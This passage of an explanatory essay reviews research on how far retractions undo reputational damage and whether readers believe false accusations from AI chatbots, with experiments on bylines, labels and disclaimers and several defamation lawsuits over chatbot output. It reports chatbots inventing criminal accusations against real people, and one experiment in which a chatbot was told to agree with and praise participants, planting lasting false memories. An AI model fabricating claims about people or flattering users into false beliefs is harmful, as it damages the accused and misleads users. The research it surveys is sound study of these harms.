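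The number of people a reader has to judge seems more important. John's readers learned more than twenty harmless things about him, so the accusation was a small part of what they knew. Readers of the political posts knew each candidate only from a short biography and two posts, one of which was the accusation. They also had 26 other candidates to think about, and Cohen and colleagues suggest this left them less capacity to revise each impression. This explanation is untested, because nobody seems to have varied the number of people while keeping the accusations the same.

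The political experiments were also much more sensitive. Each participant rated nine candidates of each kind, so the researchers could compare each person's ratings of cleared candidates with their ratings of the others. If each participant rates only one John and each group has 100 participants, an experiment has a good chance of detecting the remaining harm only if it is at least about 0.4 standard deviations, roughly what the dog experiment found.

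Much of the conflict may therefore come from the size of the studies rather than a real difference between politicians and ordinary people. About a quarter of the damage remained in the immediate ratings of politicians, about a fifth in two of the three experiments on John, and 18% in the study of the London restaurant falsely accused of having vermin. These figures come from different measures and have wide margins of error, so their similarity may be a coincidence. But a retraction that leaves a fifth or a quarter of the damage would produce this mixture of significant and non-significant results.

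### A retraction few people get

The experiments on John labelled each retraction "RETRACTION", in capitals, and other updates "ADDITION" or "CONFIRMATION". Participants could hardly miss the retractions, and they answered around 90% of the questions in a recognition test correctly. They probably also assumed that the retractions came from the researchers, who had made John up and could decide what he had done. Readers of a real retraction can more reasonably doubt whether it is true.

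In two experiments that were not about impressions of people, Ecker and Antonio (2021) found that retractions from sources with low trustworthiness had no effect. Outside the laboratory, readers rarely see a labelled retraction from a source with no stake in the matter. The experiments on John therefore measure how much of their reputation people can regain under good conditions, and most accused people should expect to regain less.

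It is also hard to tell how the capitals affected the participants' answers. Someone who has just read "did NOT" may guess that the researchers are testing whether he can ignore the accusation, and so try to be fair. A landlord reading an application in private isn't being observed by researchers, so he may not make the same effort.

### The deed and the character

A retraction may correct readers' beliefs about what happened without correcting the conclusions they drew about the person accused. In *Why Corrections (Partly) Fail*, van Huijstee, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026) had 263 Americans read a news article about a fictional fraud, then showed half of them a correction. The correction reduced belief in the fraud more than it reduced beliefs about the accused person's personality and tendencies. A second study, with 429 Dutch adults, found the same for several formats of correction.

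A withdrawn accusation can still harm the person accused because people who read about a fraud spontaneously conclude that the person is, say, greedy or dishonest. The correction establishes that the fraud didn't happen, but it doesn't address whether the person is greedy. Readers should drop that conclusion if the fraud was their only evidence for it, but they may not remember that it was, especially if they think of greed as something they know about the person and not as something they inferred.

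A smaller drop in the personality ratings does not by itself prove that more harm remained, because the article may have affected those ratings less to begin with. The experiments on John, which had a control group, give some support to the idea that more harm remained. Besides rating his likability, participants answered questions such as what kind of relationship he had with his best friend's wife. In the affair experiment, the retraction removed 94% of the accusation's effect on those answers, compared with 80% of its effect on likability. In the dog experiment, the figures were 88% and 79%. The gaps are modest, and some of the questions also touched on his character, but both gaps are in the predicted direction.

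Dian van Huijstee's dissertation, *As a Matter of Fact, Facts Don’t Always Matter* (2026), concludes that research measuring only belief has probably overestimated how well corrections work. Strong corrections that included an explanation were the most promising, although they too lowered belief more than they improved attitudes. This seems to conflict with Connor Desai's finding that explaining how a falsehood arose added nothing. The two findings may concern different kinds of explanation, since a correction can explain why a claim is wrong without explaining who made the mistake.

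*Combatting the persuasive effects of misinformation* (van Huijstee, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 657 and 427 people, that compared corrections given before a false claim with corrections given after it. Only corrections given afterward significantly reduced the claim's effect on attitudes and intentions. Negative claims were harder to correct than positive ones.

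Nyhan and Reifler (2021) offer a reason for this asymmetry. In their three experiments, discrediting false praise of a politician led people to punish the politician for it. They argue that people who learn that a claim is false try to subtract the influence they think it had on them. People will subtract too much if they overestimate the influence of praise, and too little if they underestimate the influence of an accusation, in which case some of the harm will remain although they believe they have removed it. The investors in Musolff and colleagues' experiments made a similar mistake when they said that a story had not influenced them.

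On this account, readers can also err in the accused person's favour. Cohen and colleagues note some evidence of overcorrection in the 2024 experiments on John. A reader who feels guilty for suspecting an innocent man may end up liking him more than before.

### Gut reactions

The evidence so far depends on what people are willing to say about someone. Psychologists also use implicit measures, which record quick, unintended reactions to something like a photograph instead of asking for an opinion. Thomas Mann, then a doctoral student at Cornell, reviewed this research in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology.

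In a 2006 study by Gregg, Seibt and Banaji, people read a story in which one group massacred another. The researchers then told them that the groups' names had been swapped by mistake. Participants immediately reversed their stated opinions of the groups, but their implicit reactions hardly changed and still favored the group that had first appeared innocent. The situation is similar when a chatbot attributes one man's crime to another. Readers who accept the correction may still feel uneasy when they see the innocent man's photograph.

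According to Mann, implicit reactions eventually change as people learn many details that contradict their first impression. Cone and Ferguson found in 2015 that a single extremely bad deed can overturn a good impression at once. They did not find that a single piece of good news could do the same for a bad impression, which is the change a falsely accused person needs.

Mann and Ferguson then found that news could reverse a negative implicit reaction to someone if it changed the meaning of what he had done. Their participants read about a man who broke into his neighbours' homes, rummaged through them and caused damage. Some later learned that the houses had been on fire and that he was searching for children trapped inside, and their implicit reaction to him went from negative to positive. Others learned instead that he had once jumped in front of a subway train to save a baby. A separate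 group had judged this rescue just as admirable as the one from the fire, but it improved reactions much less because it didn't change the meaning of the break-ins.

Few false allegations can be reinterpreted as something innocent. One exception is the case of the court reporter whom a chatbot falsely accused of crimes he had covered, because his job explains why his name appears beside them. The murders in the false story about Holmen never happened, so readers have nothing to reinterpret. They can only discard the claim, and implicit reactions seem resistant to that kind of correction.

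It is unclear how much these reactions matter in practice. Mann says that they predict behaviour in ways that stated opinions do not, but a quick reaction to a face is quite different from a decision about a job. They are most likely to matter when the decision is also quick, such as when an employer sorts a pile of applications with photographs. Ecker and Rodricks also found a tentative effect on ratings of the student's face, which suggests that an accusation may still affect readers after a retraction in ways that direct questions do not detect.

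### A "disputed" tag beside a face

Social media platforms have sometimes tagged a post as "disputed" instead of retracting it. Adam Eggleston and colleagues tested these tags in the study mentioned earlier, *The influence of fake news on face-trait learning*. According to its publisher's summary, *Exploring perceptions of faces paired with fake news on Twitter* (2022), 128 people in two experiments looked at made-up tweets. Each tweet paired an AI-generated face with a headline that showed the person in a good or bad light, and half the tweets carried the tag.

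Without a tag, people found faces paired with good headlines more trustworthy than faces paired with bad ones. With a tag, this difference disappeared when people rated the faces shortly after seeing the tweets, but it was present when other participants rated them after a ten-minute gap.

Participants in this study had very poor memory for which posts had carried a tag, so the tag's effect may fade as people forget it. The evidence for this is limited, though, because the two ratings came from separate experiments, and finding a difference in only one does not prove that the delay caused it. The comparison is also between praised and criticised faces, so part of the difference may come from people who were still viewed more favourably because of doubtful praise.

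A careful reader would still give some weight to a disputed headline, because the tag only indicates that someone contests the claim, and people often contest true claims. But the study calls into question whether a tag can protect someone for longer than a few minutes. If people forget the tag but remember the face and the headline, the tag protects the accused less than a retraction published as separate news.

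### Who is likely to recover

How well a person recovers from a withdrawn accusation probably depends on how much else readers learn about him. A new colleague whom a chatbot falsely accuses of fraud is in a position like John's, provided that the people around him hear a clear retraction. They will go on to learn dozens of ordinary things about him, and the accusation will become a small part of what they know. This is consistent with the work by Siegel and colleagues, in which people readily revised a bad opinion of someone whose behaviour improved.

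An applicant for a flat is more like one of the 27 candidates. The landlord knows a few facts about each applicant, including the accusation against this one, and has no reason to think hard about any of them. Even if the landlord reads, believes and remembers a refutation, the applicant may still be slightly behind the others. That can decide who gets the flat, perhaps without the landlord ever noticing that the accusation mattered.

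Even a correction that names the real culprit may not remove all the harm. After a mass shooting in Texas in 2017, someone on national television wrongly identified a man as the gunman. Kamman (2017) reports in *How Misinformation Can Persist* that Thorson told *The New York Times* such a claim can have "lingering effects on your attitudes" even when people believe the correction. She based this judgment on her research into politicians, and nobody appears to have measured what viewers thought of the man.

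The seriousness of the accusation probably matters too. If about a fifth of the damage remains whatever the accusation, then someone falsely accused of murder is left with much more damage than someone falsely accused of cutting down a tree. This estimate extrapolates from mostly milder accusations, so it could be too high or too low for murder. Readers may dismiss a murder accusation entirely because it is easy to check, or they may avoid the person because even a small doubt seems too risky.

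All these estimates assume that readers receive the retraction. If they never do, the relevant figure is John's full drop in the table, which is 1.51 points out of a possible 6 in the case of the dog.

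## Are accusations from an AI believed more or less than those from a person?

In nearly all the experiments described so far, a person or a news outlet made the accusation. An AI can be involved in several ways. Someone with a grudge against a former colleague can have a chatbot write an accusation and post it under his own name, without readers knowing that an AI wrote it. Readers may also know from a byline or label that an AI wrote it. Or they may ask a chatbot about the colleague and find the accusation in its answer. The wording, the knowledge that the accusation came from an AI, and the private conversation could each make readers more or less willing to believe it. Most experiments have tested only one of these at a time.

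Readers would often be wrong to believe a chatbot as much as a person, because an allegation from a chatbot with no data on someone is no evidence against him. So if an experiment finds that readers believe the two sources equally, that is bad for private individuals, unless readers distrust both.

### When readers see only the text

The early evidence concerns GPT-3, an OpenAI model that is now long out of date. Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023), in *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, collected real tweets on subjects that attract false claims, such as vaccines and climate change, and had GPT-3 write others. They asked 697 people whether each tweet was true and whether a person or an AI had written it.

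Participants recognised 92% of the false tweets written by people as false, compared with 89% of GPT-3's. They recognised 72% of the true tweets written by people as true, compared with 84% of GPT-3's. In both cases, they were more inclined to call a tweet true when GPT-3 had written it. They did this unknowingly, since their guesses about who had written the tweets were no better than chance, and they took most tweets of both kinds for human ones.

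Spitale and colleagues think GPT-3's text may have been easier to read. That would be another case of processing fluency, the ease that also makes repeated claims seem truer. The response times fit this explanation, because participants took about 20 seconds to judge a false tweet written by GPT-3 and 23 seconds to judge one written by a person, and tweet length didn't explain the difference. But GPT-3 wrote new tweets instead of rewording the human ones, so its false claims may also have been less outlandish.

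A comparison of human and AI headlines for the same stories also favoured the AI. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) had ChatGPT write new headlines for 16 news stories, half of them false, from the full articles. Participants who saw no labels rated ChatGPT's headlines 0.23 points more accurate than the originals on a six-point scale.

The newest large test found a much smaller difference. Stefkovics and Gere (2026), in *Beliefs and sharing intentions of human- and AI-generated fake news*, surveyed about 27,000 people in 27 European countries in May and June 2025. Each person read eight short news items about the war in Ukraine. Half were false, and OpenAI's GPT-4o had written half of the true items and half of the false ones. Without knowing this, participants rated how real each item seemed on a four-point scale. The false items written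 by AI scored about 0.05 points, or 0.07 standard deviations, higher than those written by humans. At that size, a randomly chosen rating of an AI-written false item would be higher than one of a human-written false item about 52% of the time.

Even this small advantage may not come from the wording, because GPT-4o also produced a picture for each of its items, while the human items mostly came with news photographs. People who scored well on a test of careful thinking were better at telling true items from false ones, but they too responded almost identically to the AI and human versions. Stefkovics and Gere also mention an American study of false covid news in which the AI versions seemed less accurate than the human ones.

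*Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) likewise reports that people could not distinguish AI news from human news, but the study adds little. About 98% of the texts came from AI models, which leaves very few human ones for comparison. The paper also reports 2,318 judgments from 1,054 people, which is inconsistent with its statement that each person judged at least five texts, since that would make more than 5,000 judgments.

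Readers in these studies already knew something about vaccines or the war, which limited how much the wording could sway them. Readers of an accusation against a man they don't know have no such knowledge to limit its effect. The threshold model of repetition described earlier can be used to estimate the effect roughly. If readers would otherwise believe a particular accusation half of the time, an effect as large as that of GPT-3's false tweets would raise that to about 57%, and one as large as in the European survey would raise it to about 53%. Both figures are guesses, since nobody has measured the effect with accusations.

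A malicious accuser therefore gains a little from an AI's prose, and probably more from how little effort it takes to produce. A chatbot may also help him by turning a furious, badly spelled post that could have made readers wary of him into four calm paragraphs.

### The same article under two names

In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) tested whether readers believe a text less when they know an AI wrote it. They had ChatGPT write a misleading article in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich eventually benefit everyone. They chose this topic because most people have heard of it but have no firm opinion on it.

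The first experiment had 603 American participants, in six groups of about 100. One group read the article under the byline "Alex Kennedy" and another read the same article under the byline "ChatGPT". The instructions repeated the author's name twice in bold so that participants would notice it. A control group read about a retiring radio host. After a short word puzzle, everyone rated from 0 to 10 how much they agreed with seven statements about tax cuts and the economy.

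The second experiment, with 620 people, used a new article built from seven false or misleading arguments. Spearing and colleagues had asked ChatGPT for 20 such arguments, with invented experts, statistics and quotations, and kept the seven that a separate group found most persuasive.

The article swayed readers under either name. The table shows, in standard deviations, how far each version moved readers' agreement from the control group's. These figures are approximate because they are calculated from the paper's test statistics and assume equal group sizes.

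| | Human byline | ChatGPT byline |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| Experiment 2 | 0.66 | 0.85 |

The difference between the bylines was not statistically significant in either experiment, and Spearing and colleagues conclude that the source made no difference. Their Bayes factors favour that conclusion by 2.5 to 1 in the first experiment, which is weak evidence, and by 3.1 to 1 in the second.

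In both experiments, the article persuaded readers slightly more under ChatGPT's name than under a person's. The combined advantage was about 0.19 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to just under 0.4. That isn't enough to conclude that readers find an AI more convincing than a person, but it almost rules out that they believed the article less because ChatGPT had written it.

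An economic argument may be a poor stand-in for an accusation. A reader can weigh an argument for tax cuts without caring who made it, but can judge "he cheated his business partner" only by the reliability of the source, so the byline should matter more for an accusation. The second experiment partly answers this objection. Its article relied on made-up professors and studies, which readers had no reason to accept except trust in the author, yet the byline mattered no more than in the first experiment.

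Participants also knew nothing about the human author, Alex Kennedy, beyond the name, so the experiments show that people believe ChatGPT about as much as a stranger, not that they believe it as much as a friend or a respected newspaper. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of earlier research, describes an experiment in which people found arguments less persuasive under an AI's name than under a person's, especially when the person was supposed to be an expert. It also describes one in which people thought less of an adviser once they knew it was an AI, but were just as willing to use its advice.

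Spearing and colleagues warn that the result may depend on the topic, since earlier studies found people readier to rely on an AI for technical questions than for emotional or moral ones. An accusation is hard to classify this way. Many users would expect a computer to be good at looking up whether a court convicted someone, since that is a matter of record. Whether the person is bad is a moral question, but readers tend to answer it for themselves once they believe the conviction happened.

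### Distrusting AI but believing the article

Other groups in the same experiments read the ChatGPT article with a warning or correction. In the first experiment, one group saw ChatGPT's own disclaimer after the article: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Another group read a 174-word passage before the article, explaining that AI systems pick up human biases and sometimes make things up. Psychologists call this kind of advance warning inoculation. A third group read a passage praising AI, which had no detectable effect.

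The second experiment used a longer inoculation, which warned specifically about invented experts and statistics. It also tested a debunking, which was a 77-word note after the article. The note said that fact-checkers had found some of the article's arguments misleading, and it listed common criticisms of the theory. One group received both the inoculation and the debunking.

The next table shows how much of the article's effect each measure removed, again calculated from the test statistics.

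| Measure | Share of the effect removed | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer (experiment 1) | 10% | No |
| Inoculation (experiment 1) | 11% | No |
| Inoculation (experiment 2) | 30% | No |
| Debunking (experiment 2) | 43% | Yes |
| Inoculation and debunking (experiment 2) | 76% | Yes |

The inoculation lowered participants' trust in AI-generated information in both experiments. Yet when they then read an article that they knew ChatGPT had written, it swayed them about as much as it swayed the other participants. The inoculated participants resembled the readers who distrusted *Bild* but still thought worse of the people in its headlines.

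Spearing and colleagues suggest that participants didn't know enough about economics to find the flaws in the article, so their suspicion had nothing to work with. If so, private individuals are in a bad position. A reader who has heard that chatbots invent things still can't tell which sentence about an unknown man is the invented one. (If he happens to know that the man has no sons, he can.)

Inoculation can still help, however. The second version may have had a real effect that was too small to detect in groups of this size, and it didn't differ significantly from the debunking. *Active Inoculation Against AI-Generated Misinformation*, a preprint, reports an experiment in which 400 people read either a misleading AI-written article about sunscreen or a neutral one. A passive explanation of how AI text can mislead reduced the misleading article's influence, and adding an educational activity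 reduced it further, but neither removed it completely.

Spearing and colleagues write that combining inoculation with debunking eliminated the article's influence, which is a little too strong. About a quarter of the effect remained in the group that received both, though the experiment was too small to distinguish this from zero. If real, the remaining effect would be close to the one that withdrawn accusations still had in the experiments on politicians and on John.

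### Why a label can still lower ratings

Altay and Gilardi got a different result when they labelled headlines as AI-written. The label lowered the perceived accuracy of AI-written headlines by 0.21 points on a six-point scale in their first experiment, with nearly 2,000 Americans, and by 0.12 points in their second, with about 3,000 Americans and Britons. The effect was as large for true headlines as for false ones, and the label also lowered the perceived accuracy of human-written headlines that the researchers had deliberately mislabelled. Labelling a false headline as false lowered its perceived accuracy by 0.58 points, nearly three times as much as the AI label did in the first experiment.

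The penalty for the label was almost the same size as the advantage ChatGPT's headlines had without one, which implies that a labeled AI headline seemed about as accurate as the unlabeled human original. Whether people believe "AI headlines" more or less than human ones therefore depends on whether the label is there.

In the second experiment, the label did not detectably lower ratings when the researchers explained that an AI had only polished a journalist's article or written a first draft. It did lower ratings when participants learned that the AI had chosen the topic and written everything, or when they received no explanation. Readers evidently assume that a labeled article is fully automated unless someone tells them otherwise. That assumption is correct for a chatbot's answer, so the full reduction should apply, but it is only one or two tenths of a point.

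Sample size is one of several possible reasons why Altay and Gilardi found a penalty and Spearing and colleagues did not. Groups of 100 can't reliably detect an effect this small, although that doesn't explain why Spearing and colleagues' results leaned the other way.

Altay and Gilardi's participants may also have compared headlines with and without the AI label, because they saw a mixture. In the first experiment, half of the headlines in the fully labelled condition carried the label and half did not. Altay and Gilardi cite an earlier study by Longoni and colleagues in which an AI label lowered headlines' perceived accuracy by 1.9 percentage points when participants saw only one kind of label, and by 3.6 points when they saw both AI and human labels. Someone who asks a chatbot about a neighbour sees a single answer with no human one beside it, which is more like the condition with the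 smaller effect.

Another difference is that Altay and Gilardi asked whether a headline was accurate, while Spearing and colleagues asked participants what they thought about the economy. A reader can rate an AI's claim as less accurate and still adopt the opinion it supports. If AI labels work as "allegedly" did in the gossip experiments, they will change how readers rate the text but not how they treat the person it accuses.

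However, a third experiment found no significant effect on either measure. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), participants read messages about public policies and learned that an AI or a person had written them, or learned nothing about the author. The messages shifted opinions by 9.7 percentage points on average. The labels made no significant difference to that shift, to how accurate the messages seemed or to whether people would share them. Almost 95% of those who saw a label believed it, so disbelief in the label can't explain the result.

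*When news is “written by artificial intelligence”* (Licenji and Hoxha, 2026) reviewed 47 studies of news that an AI had written or appeared to have written. Of the 28 that clearly compared credibility, most found either no difference between AI and human authorship or one that depended on circumstances such as the topic. The rest were split between finding AI news more credible and finding it less credible. Only 15 studies compared trust, a broader judgment about whether to rely on a journalist or outlet. Most of these also found no difference or a conditional one. Several found less trust in news from an AI, and none found clearly more.

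This kind of tally counts a small study that fails to detect a difference the same as a large one that rules it out, and the typical study in the review had only a few hundred participants. Still, the pattern agrees with the byline experiments. When knowing that an AI was involved reduces readers' trust, they seem more likely to lose trust in the institution that used it than to doubt the claim itself. If a newspaper publishes a chatbot's false accusation, some readers may trust the newspaper less but still believe the accusation, damaging the accused person's reputation.

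### An AI's verdict on someone else's claim

People also use chatbots to check what they have heard elsewhere, as when a tenant asks whether a rumour about his landlord is true. Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025), in *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, studied something similar with political news. They had 1,000 people rate the accuracy of 21 headlines from 0 to 10. One group saw ChatGPT's assessment of each headline, which ranged from accurate to inaccurate. A second group saw ratings of political slant from Ground News, a news comparison service, and a third saw those ratings reversed. A control group saw no assessments or ratings.

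Participants' ratings closely followed ChatGPT's verdicts, which influenced people across the political spectrum. The Ground News labels had less effect on conservatives. Likes and shares had no detectable effect.

The paper's title overstates its results. On average, the Ground News labels raised accuracy ratings slightly more than ChatGPT's assessments did. The comparison is also uneven, because the labels describe a story's political slant, not whether it is true. The close match between readers' ratings and ChatGPT's verdicts exaggerates ChatGPT's influence, because the verdicts were not randomly assigned. People might have believed the headlines ChatGPT called accurate without seeing its verdicts.

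Still, the study suggests that many people accept an AI as a neutral judge. A chatbot that correctly calls a rumour false could help the accused. But it could also confirm a false rumour because the question assumed it was true, and the reader might then count the answer as a second source.

### When the accusation comes up in a conversation

Participants in the byline experiments read an article. Spearing and colleagues note that their findings may not apply to people who talk to the AI themselves. Two experiments on false memories give some idea of the added effect of conversation.

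Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, showed 200 people a silent video of an armed robbery at a shop and then questioned most of them about it. Five of the 25 questions contained a false detail. One asked about a security camera near the spot where the robbers "dropped off the car", when they had arrived on foot. One group answered in an online survey, and a second answered a scripted "AI police chatbot". For a third group, the police chatbot ran on a language model instructed to agree with participants' answers and reinforce them. If someone accepted that there was a car, the chatbot confirmed it, explained why it mattered and praised their attention to detail. The control group answered no misleading questions.

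All participants then answered questions about what they had seen, and again a week later. The table shows the average share of the five false details that each group remembered as real.

| Type of questioning | Straight away | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Chatbot with a fixed script | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that agreed and elaborated | 36.4% | 36.8% |

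The chatbot that agreed with people planted the most false memories, and these lasted at least a week. The scripted chatbot did not plant significantly more or fewer than the survey, so it made little difference that the questions came from an "AI". The agreeing chatbot had a larger effect because it responded to people's answers and told them they were right. The groups became more alike over the week as the other participants' memories got worse. The gap in false memories between the agreeing chatbot and the control group shrank from about 26 percentage points to 16.

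No human interviewer took part, so the experiment can't show that an AI plants false memories more easily than a person does. A police officer who praised witnesses for wrong answers might plant as many false memories, or more. The closest thing to a direct comparison is an earlier study that Chan and colleagues mention. In that study, a social robot gave people wrong information before a memory test and influenced them about as much as other people did.

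The other experiment compared discussing an article with an AI to reading an AI's summary of it. In *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), 180 people read a news article on elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in Britain. Some then read an AI's summary of the article, others discussed it with a chatbot, and a control group did neither. In both the summaries and the discussions, the AI was either honest or slipped in a few false details.

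People who had talked with the misleading chatbot remembered the most false details as part of the article and the fewest true ones. The misleading summary had a weaker effect. The paper's abstract states that it increased false memories, but Hedrih (2026), in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, reports that the increase was small enough to be due to chance. Such ambiguity is to be expected with only 36 people in each group.

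It is unclear why a conversation should influence readers more than a summary does. A conversation may take longer and repeat the same details, in which case repetition explains part of the effect. People may also pay more attention to a reply to something they wrote, or find it awkward to doubt a program that has just been helping them.

Neither experiment involved an accusation, and in both the chatbot misled people because the researchers had told it to. In the robbery experiment, the chatbot also asked the loaded questions, whereas a user who asks what someone was convicted of is asking the loaded question himself.

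To form a false memory about X, a reader must also have some past with him to misremember, so the people at risk are those who know him slightly. Someone who has never heard of him can still form a false belief about him. If a chatbot tells a former colleague about a theft that never happened, she may start to remember that money used to go missing from the office. She would then have what feels like her own evidence, and withdrawing the chatbot's claim would not remove it.

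### People who acted on an AI's claim

Participants in experiments risk nothing by believing an AI, but a few cases outside the laboratory show what people do when they have something to lose.

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, alleges in a lawsuit that Google's AI repeatedly generated the false claim that the state had sued the company over deceptive sales practices. According to The Daily Upside's *When AI Hallucinations Amount to Defamation, Who’s Liable?*, the company says customers cancelled and it lost sales. Its founder said that when customers see such a red flag, "it's damn near impossible to win them back".

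In another lawsuit, the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac said that an AI summary in Google's search results had falsely described him as a sex offender. Concert organisers had cancelled one of his performances because of the summary. *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit* (Powless, 2026) reports that he filed the suit in February 2026, asked for $1.5 million in damages and dropped it on 29 July.

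Neither case is about a private individual in the strict sense, since one concerns a company and the other an award-winning musician. But both show how an accusation can do harm even when readers doubt it. A homeowner who only half suspects that the state sued one solar contractor can easily call another. A concert organiser may think the summary is probably wrong and still not want to explain to the audience why he took the risk. If people will act on a 10% chance that an accusation is true, it matters little that they would have put the chance at 20% had it come from a newspaper.

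In both cases the claim appeared in Google's results, not in a long chat. The AI summary often sits above the links, where people are used to finding an answer. Some readers may not think of it as a chatbot's guess, so they may not apply any caution they have learned about chatbots.

In a third case, the reader apparently did not believe the accusation. In 2023 ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, an American radio host, had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI, and a judge dismissed the case in May 2025. The Daily Upside reports that the judge found the journalist had understood the answer to be a hallucination. This suggests that readers can recognize a false accusation from an AI, at least when checking claims is their job.

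Cases like these can't show how often people believe such claims, because a reader who dismisses a false accusation causes no lost business to sue over. The known cases are those where the reader acted on the claim, the target found out, and a lawyer or reporter took an interest. Wolf River's losses are also still only alleged, and the company would have to prove that customers left because of the AI's claim and not because of the price.

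### An experiment that would settle it

None of these experiments tested an AI's accusation against a named private individual, but a study combining their methods would. Participants could play landlords choosing between several invented applicants for a flat, each described by a dozen ordinary facts. Most participants would also read an accusation against one applicant, for example that he had cheated a business partner, while a control group would read only the ordinary facts.

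To separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the byline, the researchers would need two versions of the same accusation, one written by a chatbot and one by a person. They would show each version to some participants under the chatbot's name and to others under a human name. They should also vary the human source, because a stranger, a friend and a local newspaper are very different sources, and "a person" is too vague to be a useful benchmark.

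To test the effect of a conversation, researchers could let half of the participants who receive the chatbot's accusation type a question about the applicant and get a live answer, while the other half read a screenshot of the same exchange. The researchers would have to script the answer so that both groups saw the same words.

Participants would then estimate how likely the applicant was to have cheated his partner, rate his character and choose a tenant, with a small payment that depended on their choice. The payment matters because the cancelled concert and the lost customers resulted from decisions rather than ratings.

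Such an experiment would have to be large. By the usual standards, each group needs roughly 16 people divided by the square of the difference to be detected, measured in standard deviations. Detecting a difference of 0.2, about what the two byline experiments suggested, requires around 400 people per group, and detecting 0.1 requires 1,600. Spearing and colleagues had about 100 per group, enough to detect a difference of 0.4.

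The researchers would also have to know how reliable participants think each source is. Someone who thinks chatbots get such things right nine times out of ten is being consistent when he believes one, even if he is wrong about chatbots. So they should tell one group that the chatbot and the friend have equally good records, which would show whether people give equal evidence equal weight. They should tell another group that the chatbot had no information about the applicant and made the accusation up. Those participants have no reason to treat him differently than the control group does. If they still turn him down more often, a better understanding of how chatbots work would not have protected him.

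## Do disclaimers and AI labels stop readers from relying on a claim?

Chatbot companies warn users that answers can be wrong, usually in a notice near the chat and in the terms of use. When someone sues over a chatbot's false accusation, the companies argue that these disclaimers would keep a reasonable reader from taking the accusation as fact. At least one American judge has accepted this argument. The argument is partly a prediction about how people read, and experiments with warnings give good reason to doubt that prediction.

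### A reader who knew better

Mark Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused Walters of embezzlement. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), a law firm's summary of the May 2025 decision, describes how ChatGPT came to produce the false statement. The journalist, Frederick Riehl, was researching a lawsuit by a gun rights group he was affiliated with. He pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT, which summarized them accurately. He then gave it a link to the same document. ChatGPT replied that it could not read documents online, but when he kept asking, it produced a summary that included the made-up accusation.

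Under Georgia law, a statement can defame someone only if a reader could reasonably take it to describe actual facts. The judge held that nobody in Riehl's position could reasonably have done so, because ChatGPT had told him that it couldn't open the link and had given a knowledge cutoff date earlier than the lawsuit, and because OpenAI's terms of use and other notices warned of inaccurate answers. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* adds that Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT could invent things, and that he had the real complaint to compare with the summary. Within about 90 minutes he had worked out that the accusation was false.

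According to the order, quoted in Eric Goldman's blog post *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a reasonable user like Riehl would not have believed the accusation "without attempting to verify it". The judge therefore assumed that readers check what a chatbot tells them, not that they dismiss it. Checking was easy for Riehl, a journalist who had the document. A landlord who reads that an applicant once cheated a business partner has no such document and may not find one if he searches.

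The judge also held that the output carried no defamatory meaning because its one reader, Riehl, did not believe it. She rejected the claim on two other grounds, so it would have failed even if Riehl had believed every word. As a public figure, Walters had to prove that OpenAI knew the statement was probably false, and he had not shown even that it was careless. He had also admitted that the statement did him no damage. Eric Goldman's blog warns against reading much into such a weak lawsuit, but it points out that no lawsuit of this kind can succeed if disclaimers are enough to rule out defamation.

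Most of the judge's reasons do not apply to an ordinary reader, who has the disclaimers but not the refused link, the cut-off date, the original document or Riehl's experience. Walters had argued that the disclaimers should not count for much. According to Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*, he compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who begins with "I don't know if this is true or not, but". The gossip experiments give his argument some support, since "allegedly" did very little to protect the people being gossiped about.

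Nataly Tedone, a lawyer writing for the media law blog Inforrm a year after the decision, thinks the judge's assumption may become harder to defend. As chatbots become more accurate and people use them for more of their work, she expects users to be more inclined to accept an answer without checking it, despite the disclaimer.

### Courts that were less sure

In July 2026, a Delaware Superior Court judge refused to dismiss a similar case, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, alleges that Google's AI tools falsely accused him of sexual assault and other crimes, and Google has not argued that the accusations are true. Google relied on the Walters decision and on its disclaimers. The judge answered that the Georgia court in Walters had ruled after both sides had gathered evidence, while she did not yet know which disclaimer Google had shown to whom. She left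 the question of the disclaimers for a later stage.

She also noted that the law differs in Delaware, which requires proof that a reader would understand the statement as damaging, but not that a reader believed it. This makes readers' private doubts less important, which is sensible if accusations do harm even when readers doubt them. Starbuck says that some people did take the claims seriously. By his account, one woman asked him whether the assault allegations were real, and another person seemed to believe a false claim that he had taken part in the January 2021 riot at the US Capitol. None of this has been tested at trial, and the ruling only allows him to try to prove it.

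Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted on X that the campaign group Campact received a large share of its money from the German federal government. Campact denied this, and xAI offered nothing to support it. In September 2025, Hamburg's regional court treated the claim as untrue and banned xAI from repeating it (LG Hamburg, 2025). The court expected users to give the post special weight because Grok describes its own statements as based on facts, and it saw no reason to think they would discount the post because an AI wrote it.

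In May 2026, a Munich court rejected a similar defence from Google in a case about AI search summaries that falsely linked two publishing companies to scams (LG München I, 2026). The summaries appeared when someone searched for a publisher's name with the German word for a scam, a combination that Google's search box suggested. *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*, a news report, says Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges answered that nothing in the summary indicated to readers that it was unreliable. Google said it would appeal.

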